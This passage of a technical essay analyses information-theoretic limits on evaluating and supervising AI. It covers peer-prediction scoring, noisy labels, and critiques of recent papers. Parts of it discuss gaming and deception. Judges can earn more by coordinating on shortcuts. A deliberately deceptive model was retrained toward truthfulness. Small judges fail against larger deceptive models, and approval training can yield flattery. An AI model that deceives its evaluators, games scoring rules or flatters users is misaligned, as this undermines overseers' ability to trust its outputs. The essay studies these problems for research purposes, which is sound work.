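| Reports honestly | 68% | 0.096 bits |
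| Answers at random on half of the items | 59% | 0.023 bits |
| Approves everything | 50% | 0 |
| Reverses every verdict | 32% | 0.096 bits |

Answering at random half the time halves the judge's edge over a coin toss and cuts the score to about a quarter of its original value. Reversing every verdict leaves the score unchanged. The theorem therefore shows that no distortion scores higher than honest reporting, though some score equally well.

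If the judges' mistakes are independent once the target is fixed, the score is also a lower bound on the information each judge provides about the target. J₂ then depends on J₁ only through the target, so I(J₁;J₂) can't exceed I(J₁;Y). In this example, the score is 0.096 bits, and each judge provides 0.278 bits about the target. Without that independence, a high score may be unrelated to the target.

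### Can judges earn more by reporting something else?

The theorem compares an honest verdict only with distorted versions of the same verdict, not with a report about some other property of the item. Suppose half of the exam answers are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. Two judges who both say "yes" to every long answer and "no" to every short one share one bit per item, about ten times what they would share if they read the answers and judged their correctness.

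If only one judge switches to reporting length, that judge scores zero, so honesty is stable once both judges practise it. But the shortcut is just as stable and scores much higher. Lu and colleagues cite a similar finding about peer grading, where all graders can settle on a low-effort shortcut, and no other stable outcome would make one of them better off without making another worse off. They also describe a remedy, which is to reward only the information that the reports share beyond the shortcut. If L is the length of the answer, the score becomes I(R₁;R₂|L), which is zero for two judges who report length. This remedy works only if somebody has identified the shortcut in advance.

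Judges can also score higher because of a shared bias, without coordinating or cheating. In the earlier example with deceptive exam answers, each judge is right 80% of the time, but their shared mistakes raise their agreement to 78%. Their judgements share 0.242 bits of information, 2.5 times as much as those of equally accurate judges who err independently.

The best judge can even get the lowest score. Suppose one answer in ten is deceptive, and two judges always go by appearance. They are right 90% of the time and share one bit of information with each other. A third judge who is always right shares only 0.531 bits with either of them, so an evaluator who used these scores to choose judges would dismiss the third.

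### How many items must two judges share?

The organiser has to estimate the mutual information from a limited number of reports. For the theorem to carry over exactly, the estimate must be unbiased, meaning that the average payment equals the true value. Shannon's mutual information, the measure used so far, has no unbiased estimate from any fixed number of items. This is because the average payment under any rule based on k items is a polynomial in the probabilities of the possible reports, whereas Shannon's measure contains logarithms.

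Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, therefore consider every measure that obeys the data processing inequality and is zero for independent reports. They prove that three shared items are never enough for an unbiased estimate of such a measure, unless the measure is always zero. With yes/no reports and four or five items, exactly one measure works, apart from changes of scale:

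16 × (P(yes,yes) × P(no,no) − P(yes,no) × P(no,yes))²

This is the determinant mutual information, which Kong had introduced earlier. With four items, the payment rule with the least variation is short:

- The judges receive 8/3 if they both say "yes" twice and both say "no" twice, or if they disagree on all four items, twice in each direction.
- They lose 4/3 if each of the four possible pairs of reports occurs once.
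- They receive nothing in all other cases.

For the two 80% judges, the true value is 0.13. They receive 8/3 about 8% of the time, lose 4/3 about 7% of the time and otherwise get nothing. The standard deviation is 0.84, more than six times the average payment, so a score based on four items is unbiased but far from reliable.

With 100 shared items, the standard deviation falls to about 0.07. A judge who answers at random half the time has a true score of 0.03. If that judge and an honest one each share 100 items with a different honest partner, the half-random judge scores higher about 10% of the time. With 400 items each, this happens less than 1% of the time.

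Shannon mutual information has no unbiased estimate, but this matters little when reports are "yes" or "no". With 100 items, an estimate from the raw frequencies is too high by about 0.007 bits on average, while its random variation is about 0.05 bits. With five grades instead of two verdicts, the bias grows to roughly 0.12 bits, which is more than the information the two 80% judges actually share.

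*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the unbiased results to longer scales. If both judges use a scale with n grades, 2n shared items are necessary and sufficient, or ten for a five-star scale. If one judge uses a five-star scale and the other says only "yes" or "no", no fixed number of items is enough, and any payment to the first judge that meets the two conditions must average zero.

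Aznag and colleagues avoid the minimum of four items by letting the number vary. One of their schemes needs only three on average, but a judge can exploit it. If the first two pairs of reports are the same, the judge gets more items until they repeat their first report, and the payment grows the longer this takes. A judge who notices can avoid that report and raise the payment for as long as they are willing to continue. The data processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the judge treats every item the same way.

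### Scoring written judgements

Two written reviews of a paper almost never match word for word, so nobody can count how often each pair of reports occurs. Lu and colleagues use a language model to supply the missing probabilities. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned this approach into a benchmark for models that write peer reviews. Their measure, GEM, compares a model's review x with another review y of the same paper:

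log P(y | x) − log P(y)

If reading review x makes review y eight times as likely, the score is 3 bits. The average score over many papers estimates the mutual information between the two reviewers. Review y can contain mistakes because it serves as a second opinion, not an answer key.

Two reviews of one paper also share its topic and vocabulary, which raises the score even if neither review judges the paper's quality. GEM reduces this effect by having a language model summarise both reviews in a standard style. A variant called GEM-S also conditions on the paper's abstract, so repeating the abstract adds little to the score.

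Xu and colleagues found that GEM-S agreed with human grades of a set of reviews about as well as GPT-4o did when asked to grade the reviews directly. When they added meaningless sentences to the reviews or had a model rephrase them, GPT-4o's grades rose, but the GEM scores did not rise significantly.

Lu and colleagues found that related scores rank human reviews above GPT-4's, and GPT-4's above GPT-3.5's. This ranking is harder to interpret because they compared each review with a different review written by a human. Human reviewers may predict each other better partly because they share interests and habits.

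Xu and colleagues also prove that a reviewer whose reviews are a noisier version of another's can't score higher than that other reviewer, except by a margin that allows for errors in the language model's probabilities. They assume that the two reviewers are independent given the paper, which is a much weaker assumption than independence given the paper's quality. For example, two reviewers who are both misled by the same introduction satisfy the assumption but still share a mistake.

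### Asking whether two answers have the same source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replaced probabilities with a simple question. They showed a language model two responses and asked whether both came from the same source, such as the same news article. Some pairs did, and in others the responses came from different articles. The score is

TPR + TNR − 1

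where TPR is the share of same-source pairs that the model recognises and TNR the share of different-source pairs that it recognises. A model that gets 90% of the first kind and 80% of the second right gives a score of 0.70.

This estimates a measure similar to mutual information but based on total variation distance, which also obeys the data processing inequality. The true value for the two 80% judges is 0.18, and it falls to 0.09 if one of them answers at random half the time. A model that is bad at recognising sources will on average give a score below the true value.

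They chose this measure partly because large amounts of Shannon information are hard to certify. By their theorem, if nothing is known about how responses are distributed, 1,000 pairs can't reliably certify more than about 25 bits, and ten times as many pairs raise that limit by only 6.6 bits. Total variation distance avoids this obstacle because it never exceeds one. But the theorem sets only an upper limit on what anyone can certify, and experiments are needed to test whether the measure resists manipulation.

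The experiments covered two translation datasets, seven summarisation datasets and one set of peer reviews. For each task, GPT-4o mini wrote responses under about 30 instructions. Some asked for faithful work, some for a different style, and others for distortions or minimal effort. The researchers tested whether pairs of faithful responses scored higher than mixed pairs, which had one faithful response and one distorted or low-effort response. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful pair scores higher than a randomly chosen mixed pair, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

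| Method | Translation and summaries | Peer review |
|---|---|---|
| "Same source?" | 0.70–0.77 | 0.54 |
| Two other information measures | 0.64–0.74 | 0.42–0.48 |
| "Which is better?", with the source text | 0.65–0.74 | 0.48 |

Robertson and Koyejo give a range of 0.64 to 0.77 for the three information measures, but this excludes peer review, where all three did badly. The same-source question averaged an AUC of 0.73 over the ten datasets, compared with 0.66 for asking the same model which response was better. The test somewhat favours the same-source question, since it is about whether two responses match. The test was also not part of the preregistered plan.

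The quality question did better in a second comparison, which used the average scores of good and bad responses. With the source text, its scores separated the two groups by more than half a standard deviation on nine of ten datasets. Without the source text, they did so on only four, and on three the bad responses scored higher. A model that sees only two summaries has little way to tell which one is invented. The same-source question is also asked without the source text, but answering it doesn't require knowing which response is true.

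The scores for individual types of response show that poor responses can score high on shared information. Real human peer reviews scored 0.82, while GPT-4o mini's deliberately lazy reviews scored 0.89 and its faithful ones 0.90. News summaries rewritten as conspiracy theories scored 0.62, close to the 0.64 for human-written reference summaries. The quality question did no better on the summaries, with results that favored the conspiracy theories over the human-written ones by a wide margin.

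Robertson and Koyejo also altered the responses in four superficial ways, such as changing the case of every fifth letter or adding rows of the letter X. On a dataset of Reddit posts, the AUC of the same-source question fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76. The AUC of the quality question with the source text fell to between 0.54 and 0.67.

However, all four alterations raised the raw same-source scores. Changing the case of letters can't add information about the source, yet it raised the average score by 0.07, so the model's estimate must have moved closer to the true quantity or exceeded it by chance. A writer rewarded according to the estimate can therefore gain from a change that is worthless under the theorem. The researchers didn't test writers who pack in as many details from the source as possible. That strategy could raise even the true quantity while making the text worse.

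### Training models on these scores

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used a similar score to train language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate, possibly much smaller model estimates how likely each answer is. As in GEM, an answer scores well if seeing it raises the probability this separate model assigns to the other answers. The model being trained then learns to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each question over the lowest-scoring one.

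The experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. Training on 120,000 such pairs restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. This worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge model. In separate tests, judge models did worse than random guessing when assessing deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

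This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the information about the truth comes from the models that answer. The small model only has to detect that one answer makes another more likely, which doesn't require the right answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is each model's best strategy if the others are honest and all models share the same beliefs about how their answers are related. They then relax the assumption of shared beliefs for large, diverse groups. Suppose that seeing one answer changes the probability of another by at most a factor of 2.7, and that the models' own probabilities differ by at most the same factor. For four-option questions, about 1,470 answering models and as many scoring models are then enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that dishonesty gains at most 0.1 natural units (0.14 bits). Smaller groups may also work, because the formula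 doesn't give the minimum number. The training experiment succeeded with four copies of one model, which is evidence about that set-up but doesn't test the theorem.

The theorem also defines honesty as reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is true. Copies of one model are likely to share many misconceptions. When one copy honestly reports a shared misconception, its report helps predict the others' answers, so the score can reward the mistake and training can reinforce it.

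## Can an evaluator be more accurate than the people who teach and grade it?

When a company trains a grading model on labels from people, some of the labels are wrong. The model can still become more accurate than those people if their mistakes are random.

Suppose teachers label exam answers as correct or incorrect, and each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The model must find the right marking rule among 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely candidates. Identifying the right one takes 20 bits of information, and each label provides at most 0.278 bits. For a 90% chance of success, the weak form of Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 62 labels, and the full form gives 64.

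These are minimum numbers, and a simple method shows how many labels are enough. The learner chooses the rule that agrees with the most labels. The right rule agrees with about 80% of them, and a wrong rule that differs from it on half of all answers agrees with about 50%. The learner can choose the wrong rule only if at least half of the labels are wrong on the answers where the two rules differ. By the Chernoff bound for 80% judges, the chance of this with k such labels is at most 0.8ᵏ. Since about half of all labels fall on those answers, the bound for m labels in total is 0.9ᵐ. If there are a million wrong rules, all of this kind, the chance that the learner chooses any of them is below 10% with 154 labels.

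Rules that are nearly right take more labels to eliminate. With 1,609 labels, the same argument gives a 90% chance that the learner chooses a rule that is right on more than 95% of answers, even though only 80% of the labels are right.

In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved that choosing the rule that agrees with the most labels works if the errors are independent and affect fewer than half of the labels on average. They also showed that finding this rule can take an impractical amount of computation.

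The data processing inequality still holds, because the unknown fact here is the rule and the chain is

right rule → labels → chosen rule

The rule the learner chooses can't carry more information about the right rule than the labels do, but 154 labels can carry up to 42.8 bits, and the learner needs only 20. The trained model also reads each new answer before judging it, so it doesn't depend on a teacher's verdict on that answer, which would supply 0.278 bits.

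The learner's success also depends on the truth being one of a million known rules. If any pattern of correct and incorrect answers were possible, the learner could not use labels on some answers to judge the others. It would then need several labels for every answer, as a panel does.

### Which mistakes set a floor?

In the earlier example with deceptive exam answers, the judges are also right 80% of the time, but 87.5% of their verdicts on deceptive answers are wrong. A model that learns from an unlimited number of their labels will learn to judge answers by appearance and be right on 90% of them. It is ten percentage points more accurate than the judges because it has removed their random errors. More labels would not reduce the remaining 10% error, which a large panel of these judges would also have.

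*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) proves a lower bound for cases where the labels can't show which of two rules is the intended one. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In Anahtarci's example, a language model labels comments as toxic or safe. The instructions don't mention sarcasm, so they could mean that sarcastic attacks are toxic or that only literal insults are. The model labels "That was a brilliant move, genius" as toxic, and it would do so whichever meaning whoever wrote the instructions intended.

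Let D be the share of items on which the two candidate rules disagree. If the labels would look the same under both rules, then for every learner and any number of labels,

worst-case error ≥ D / 2

The labels are the same whichever rule applies, so the learner can't adapt its verdicts to the correct rule. Where the rules disagree, a verdict can match only one of them, so the learner's error rates under the two rules add up to at least D, and at least one of them must be D/2 or more. If 10% of comments are sarcastic, this lower bound is 5%. A learner that picks one of the two rules by coin toss achieves it on average.

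This floor holds even when the labelling is careful. The model in the example may apply its own interpretation perfectly, and its labels are right on at least 90% of comments under either meaning. The bound applies to the worse of the two cases. A learner that copies the labels makes no errors if sarcasm was meant to count, but is wrong on 10% of comments if it wasn't.

A little outside information can remove the floor. Anahtarci's more general bound is

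worst-case error ≥ (D / 2) × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two possible sets of labels are, from 0 for identical to 1 for never alike. Suppose one label in a hundred comes from the author of the instructions, who knows what they mean, and the model supplies the rest. If sarcasm doesn't count, about one label in a thousand will be a sarcastic comment marked "safe", which would never occur under the other reading. With 1,000 labels the bound falls from 5% to 1.8%, and with 5,000 it falls to 0.03%.

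Anahtarci also proposes a way to measure the ambiguity. An auditor counts a label as admissible if the model gives it at least a chosen probability, then finds the share of items with two or more admissible labels. Half of that share is a floor on the error rate of a learner that has to be ready for any combination of admissible labels. If 30% of 1,000 unlabelled test items have two admissible labels, half the share is 15%, and subtracting a margin for sampling error gives a certified floor of 12.9% at 95% confidence. Items with three admissible labels raise the exact floor, because a blind guess among three is wrong two thirds of the time.

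In a test with Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, one wording of the instructions gave a floor above zero and a paraphrase gave zero. Anahtarci also gave the model two explicit readings of the instructions, but the resulting labels failed the check needed to apply the certificate to them. The certified number therefore measures how undecided one model is about one prompt. It may have little to do with what people would find ambiguous, and a result of zero may only mean that the model is overconfident.

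### Does limited human judgement set a general ceiling?

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, claims a much broader limit on systems trained with human feedback. Cao's model is a chain in which people turn what they want into an internal judgement and then express that judgement as feedback:

what people want → internal judgement → feedback

Each step can carry only so much information, and the smaller of the two amounts caps the whole chain. Call this cap C. If there are M equally likely things that people might want, and acting on the wrong one counts as a complete failure, the weak form of Fano's inequality gives

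error ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With a million possibilities and feedback that carries at most 5 bits, the error rate is at least 70%. The formula doesn't include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that collecting more of them can't lower the error below this limit.

However, the learner in this theorem must act on a single piece of feedback. When Cao considers a dataset with many labels, each label belongs to a new, independently drawn target. The bound doesn't depend on the number of labels because no target is judged more than once. The bound is correct for that problem, which is like an exam where each answer gets one mark and the examiner can only collect more marks on other answers.

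If people judge the same target n times, the feedback can carry up to nC bits. In the example with 5 bits, the minimum error falls from 70% with one judgement to 45% with two and 20% with three. With four, the formula allows an error of zero. In the example with a million marking rules, the formula correctly gives a minimum error of 93.6% after a single label that is wrong 20% of the time, but 154 labels were enough to bring the error below 10%.

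More judgements help only if each adds new information. Someone who forms an opinion once and states it ten times can't convey more than the opinion contains, so Cao's cap on the internal judgement still applies. Ten people who form their opinions separately can convey more, and so can one person who judges ten different cases governed by the same rule. If all ten people share a misconception, their judgements will still leave some possibilities indistinguishable, as in the sarcasm example.

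Cao draws on economics and cognitive science to argue that a judge is limited, citing Herbert Simon's 1955 account of decision-makers with limited resources and later work in which people plan using simplified pictures of a task. This is good evidence that one judgement carries limited information, but not that there is a limit on the information many judgements carry together, which the claim about dataset size requires.

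Cao also concludes that more complex human values require higher-capacity feedback. More labels can supply that capacity if the information from separate judgements can accumulate. When each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, going from a million candidate rules to a billion raises Fano's minimum by about 32 labels.

The paper pairs its lower bound with an upper bound on error that depends on the same capacity. Cao scores each action by its expected true loss given the feedback, so that both bounds apply to the same quantity. Calculating this score requires knowing how the feedback relates to what people want, which is usually unknown. Cao leaves measuring capacity to future work, so the theory doesn't yet give a number for any real group of labellers.

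One of Cao's explanations is that once a model has learned everything the feedback contains about what people want, further training can only fit other regularities in the feedback, such as a liking for flattery. This explanation doesn't depend on the missing number of labels. It plausibly explains why models trained on human approval flatter their users, and it assumes that the mistakes in the feedback recur.

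### Does the best fit to human labels differ from the truth?

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, claims that learning from people leaves an error floor whenever their labels don't contain all the information about the truth. The main theorem makes three main assumptions:

- All information about the truth reaches the learner through people.
- With enough data, the learner fits the human labels as well as possible.
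- Every model that fits the human labels as well as possible has a true error at least γ above the lowest achievable, with γ greater than zero.

Under the theorem, the learner's error stays at least γ above the lowest achievable error. This follows almost immediately from the third assumption, which already includes that minimum gap, so the theorem can't show that incomplete labels create one.

Random errors are a counterexample to the broader claim. A label that is wrong 20% of the time leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty, so it is far from complete. But the rule that best fits such labels is still correct, and γ is zero.

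The paper supports its claim with versions of the result in six branches of theory. The information-theoretic version compares the information in a human label with the information needed for a given accuracy. If labels are wrong 20% of the time, this version implies that no learner can have an error rate below 20%, but the learner with 1,609 labels had an error rate below 5%. The proof treats the verdict on an item as depending only on the learner's parameters. A real learner also takes the item as input and can judge it by a rule learned elsewhere.

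The version for training on human preferences fails for a simpler reason. It states that a bias in people's preferences always leads to a worse choice unless the bias is the same for every option. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and people overrate the best one by 0.1. They still choose the best answer, even though the bias is uneven.

Two of the versions are sound and depend on the same condition as Anahtarci's bound. In one, people give the same labels for two different truths. In the other, two tasks look identical in the human description but should get different scores, so any prediction must be off by at least half the difference for one of them.

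Rodriguez Dominguez reasonably expects the assumed gap to occur in practice. Human labels contain distorted preferences and lose detail when people put a judgement into words, and other researchers have found that models trained to score well on a learned measure of approval can get worse at the real task. These errors recur, so they can move the best fit away from the truth. The paper also includes random noise in its floor, but with enough data, noise of the kind described above adds nothing to it. The size of the gap for a given task has to be measured by experiment.

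### What did the experiments show?

Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small language models to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Some versions learned only from human labels, and others learned from human labels mixed with a score from another small model. The table gives the share of test pairs they ranked correctly.

| Model | Human labels only | Best mixture | Human only, 2,000 pairs | Human only, 16,000 pairs |
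|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 39.9% | 45.8% | 37.3% | 43.7% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.3% | 44.0% | 35.5% | 44.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 44.1% | 46.5% | 34.9% | 45.7% |

The first two columns of results used 1,000 training pairs. Every figure in the table is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. With 300 test pairs, 39.9% is 3.5 standard deviations below chance, and reversing all of that model's verdicts would give 60.1%. A lack of information can lower accuracy to chance but not below it, so a fault in the set-up, such as a reversed sign, seems a more likely cause than a limit on human supervision.

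Even without this problem, the test couldn't have measured the floor. The correct answers were human preferences too, so a model that learned those preferences perfectly, including their biases, would have scored well. Accuracy was also still rising at the largest training size for BERT-tiny and RoBERTa-base. The paper states that the mixture matched or beat human labels at every size, but with 8,000 pairs, human labels alone did slightly better for all three models.

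An artificial task with a known true score was no more informative. Accuracy was 51.0% without human labels and 49.3% with human labels only, so neither system could rank the pairs.

The remaining experiments used tasks with answers that a computer can check. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution. A system based on human labels picked the correct one 69.6% of the time. Adding an outside check with a quarter of the weight raised accuracy to 86.8%, and giving it half the weight raised accuracy to 98.3%. The check used the same answer key that determined which solution counted as correct, so using the check alone had to give 100%.

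The same is true of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The model of human preferences was right on 48.1% of pairs. Running the programs against their tests was right on all of them, because a program was defined as correct if it passed those tests. An equal mixture of the two also scored 48.1%, which Rodriguez Dominguez attributes to how the scores were rescaled before mixing. An outside check that contains all the necessary information doesn't help if the aggregator discards that information.

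Running code is still a valuable check outside this experiment, but tests cover only some inputs, and somebody has to decide what the program should do. If the instructions can be read two ways and the tests assume one, a program that follows the other will fail the tests even if it works well.

### When the checker is another model

A model that checks answers by reading them is a weaker safeguard, because it can miss the same kind of mistake every time. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured this in a system where a small "student" model answers first. A second model, the checker, reads the answer and either accepts it or replaces it with a stronger model's answer. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the true error and did not show it to the checker.

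With a Qwen2.5-7B student on GSM8K and GPT-4o mini as the checker, the error rate of the delivered answers appeared to be about 3%, based on the checker's verdicts. The true rate was between 14% and 32%, depending on the round of training. These figures come from a single training run, so the changes between rounds may not repeat, but the gap between the apparent and true rates is too large to be explained by chance.

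The checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest student and 55% of those from a student 28 times larger. Rajput and colleagues explain that stronger students make subtler mistakes. On harder mathematics problems, a better checker cut the share of accepted errors from 42% to about 5%, but it rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong.

They also tried training the student on corrections of the answers that the checker had rejected. In theory, this does not correct the mistakes that the checker accepts. If the student is wrong on 39% of problems and the checker accepts 42% of those wrong answers, about 16% of all answers would stay wrong even if training removed every rejected error, unless it also fixed some of the accepted ones. The real experiments did not test this lower limit, because the training made every student worse.

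### How wrong reference labels change the score

An evaluator's measured accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the reference labels. If a fraction r of yes/no reference labels are wrong at random, independently of the evaluator's mistakes, then

measured accuracy = r + (1 − 2r) × true accuracy

When 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect evaluator scores 90%. An evaluator that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, because it matches the label when both are right (85.5%) or both are wrong (0.5%). Random errors in the labels therefore lower the scores of good evaluators and shrink the differences between them, but don't change their ranking.

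The analyst has to know the labels' error rate, as with the earlier correction of a reported failure rate. Someone who believed that only 5% of the labels were wrong would conclude from the same 86% that the true accuracy was 90%.

The formula fails if the evaluator and the reference labels share mistakes. Suppose the graders who wrote the answer key always went by appearance, so the key is wrong on the 10% of exam answers that are deceptive. An evaluator that also goes by appearance scores 100%, and one that is always right scores 90%. Selecting evaluators by this score would favour the one that shares the graders' mistakes.

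Comparing an evaluator with the people who taught it has the same weakness. Agreeing with them more than they agree with each other doesn't prove that the evaluator is more accurate. If teachers make random errors on 20% of items, two of them agree on 68%, and an evaluator that has learned the right rule agrees with each of them on 80%. But a model that has learned the wrong rule can show the same pattern. The judges who are misled by deceptive answers agree with each other on 78% of items, and a model that goes by appearance agrees with each of them on 87.5%, while a perfect evaluator would agree with each of them on only 80%.

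Better labels for part of the data can correct the score. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) study projects in which people check a sample of automated labels and an expert then rechecks some of the human ones. Earlier methods usually treated the human labels as correct, but Chew and Williams use the expert's decisions to correct them, then use the corrected labels to correct the automated ones.

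The method requires choosing the expert's cases at random with known probabilities. Suppose two graders agree on 900 answers and disagree on 100. The expert reviews a random half of the disputed answers and a random tenth of the agreed ones. If 3 of the 90 agreed answers have the wrong label, each represents ten, so about 30 of the 900 are probably wrong. An expert who reviewed only disputed answers would have missed all of these errors.

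In simulations, adding ordinary human labels to the expert's labels reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10% to 17%, provided the ordinary labels contained useful information. Chew and Williams define the truth as the label the expert procedure would give, so the corrected score will contain any recurring bias in that procedure.

### When people disagree about the answer

For some questions, the reference label is one person's answer, and others would have answered differently. If people split 60/30/10 between three options, an evaluator that knows only this split can match a randomly chosen person at most 60% of the time, by always giving the most common answer. Fano's inequality gives a looser limit of 64.4%, based on the split's entropy of 1.295 bits. Over a whole dataset, the limit is the average share of the most common answer. If half of the questions have this split and people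 are unanimous on the rest, no such evaluator can score above 80%.

This ceiling doesn't limit true accuracy when the question has a right answer. Teachers who make random errors on 20% of exam answers split 80/20 on each one, and an evaluator that matches them 80% of the time may be right every time. If it is, grading it against the most common answer of a hundred teachers would raise its measured accuracy to nearly 100%. When a question has no single right answer, such as which factor matters most in choosing a job, researchers may want to know the split itself.

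Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, examine questions of this second kind, where a language model imitates how people answer surveys. They argue that the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. A recorded answer is therefore one draw from a range of possible answers, and a perfect imitation can fail to match it.

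If people split 60/30/10 across three options, a model that reproduces these percentages exactly gets the same score as one that puts 100% on the first option, because both have the same most likely answer. When the recorded answer is one of the less common ones, a model that is certain of that answer scores higher than the model that reproduces the percentages. A model that instead draws its answers at random from the correct percentages matches a random person only 46% of the time, compared with 60% for a model that always gives the most common answer.

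Wang and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions. They asked 193 people to spread "probability balls" over the options of 100 survey questions to show how likely they were to choose each one. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model using one answer per person and question. Ordinary training pushes the model towards certainty about that answer. Their method instead trains it on the mix of answers that similar people gave to the same question. This reduced the average distance between the model's predictions and people's stated distributions from 0.395 to 0.272, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the maximum.

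In the experiment, the single answer used for training was always the option with the most balls, whereas the theory concerns an answer drawn at random. The results show that pooling helps a model recover the less likely options, but the experiment didn't test how well the model handles randomly drawn answers.

The 60% ceiling can also be too low when the evaluator knows whom it is trying to match. If the answers split because people hold different but stable opinions, information about each person can raise the ceiling, in principle to 100%. If instead each person is undecided and gives the three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, background information won't help. Asking the same people again later can distinguish the two cases, since a single answer from each person is consistent with both.
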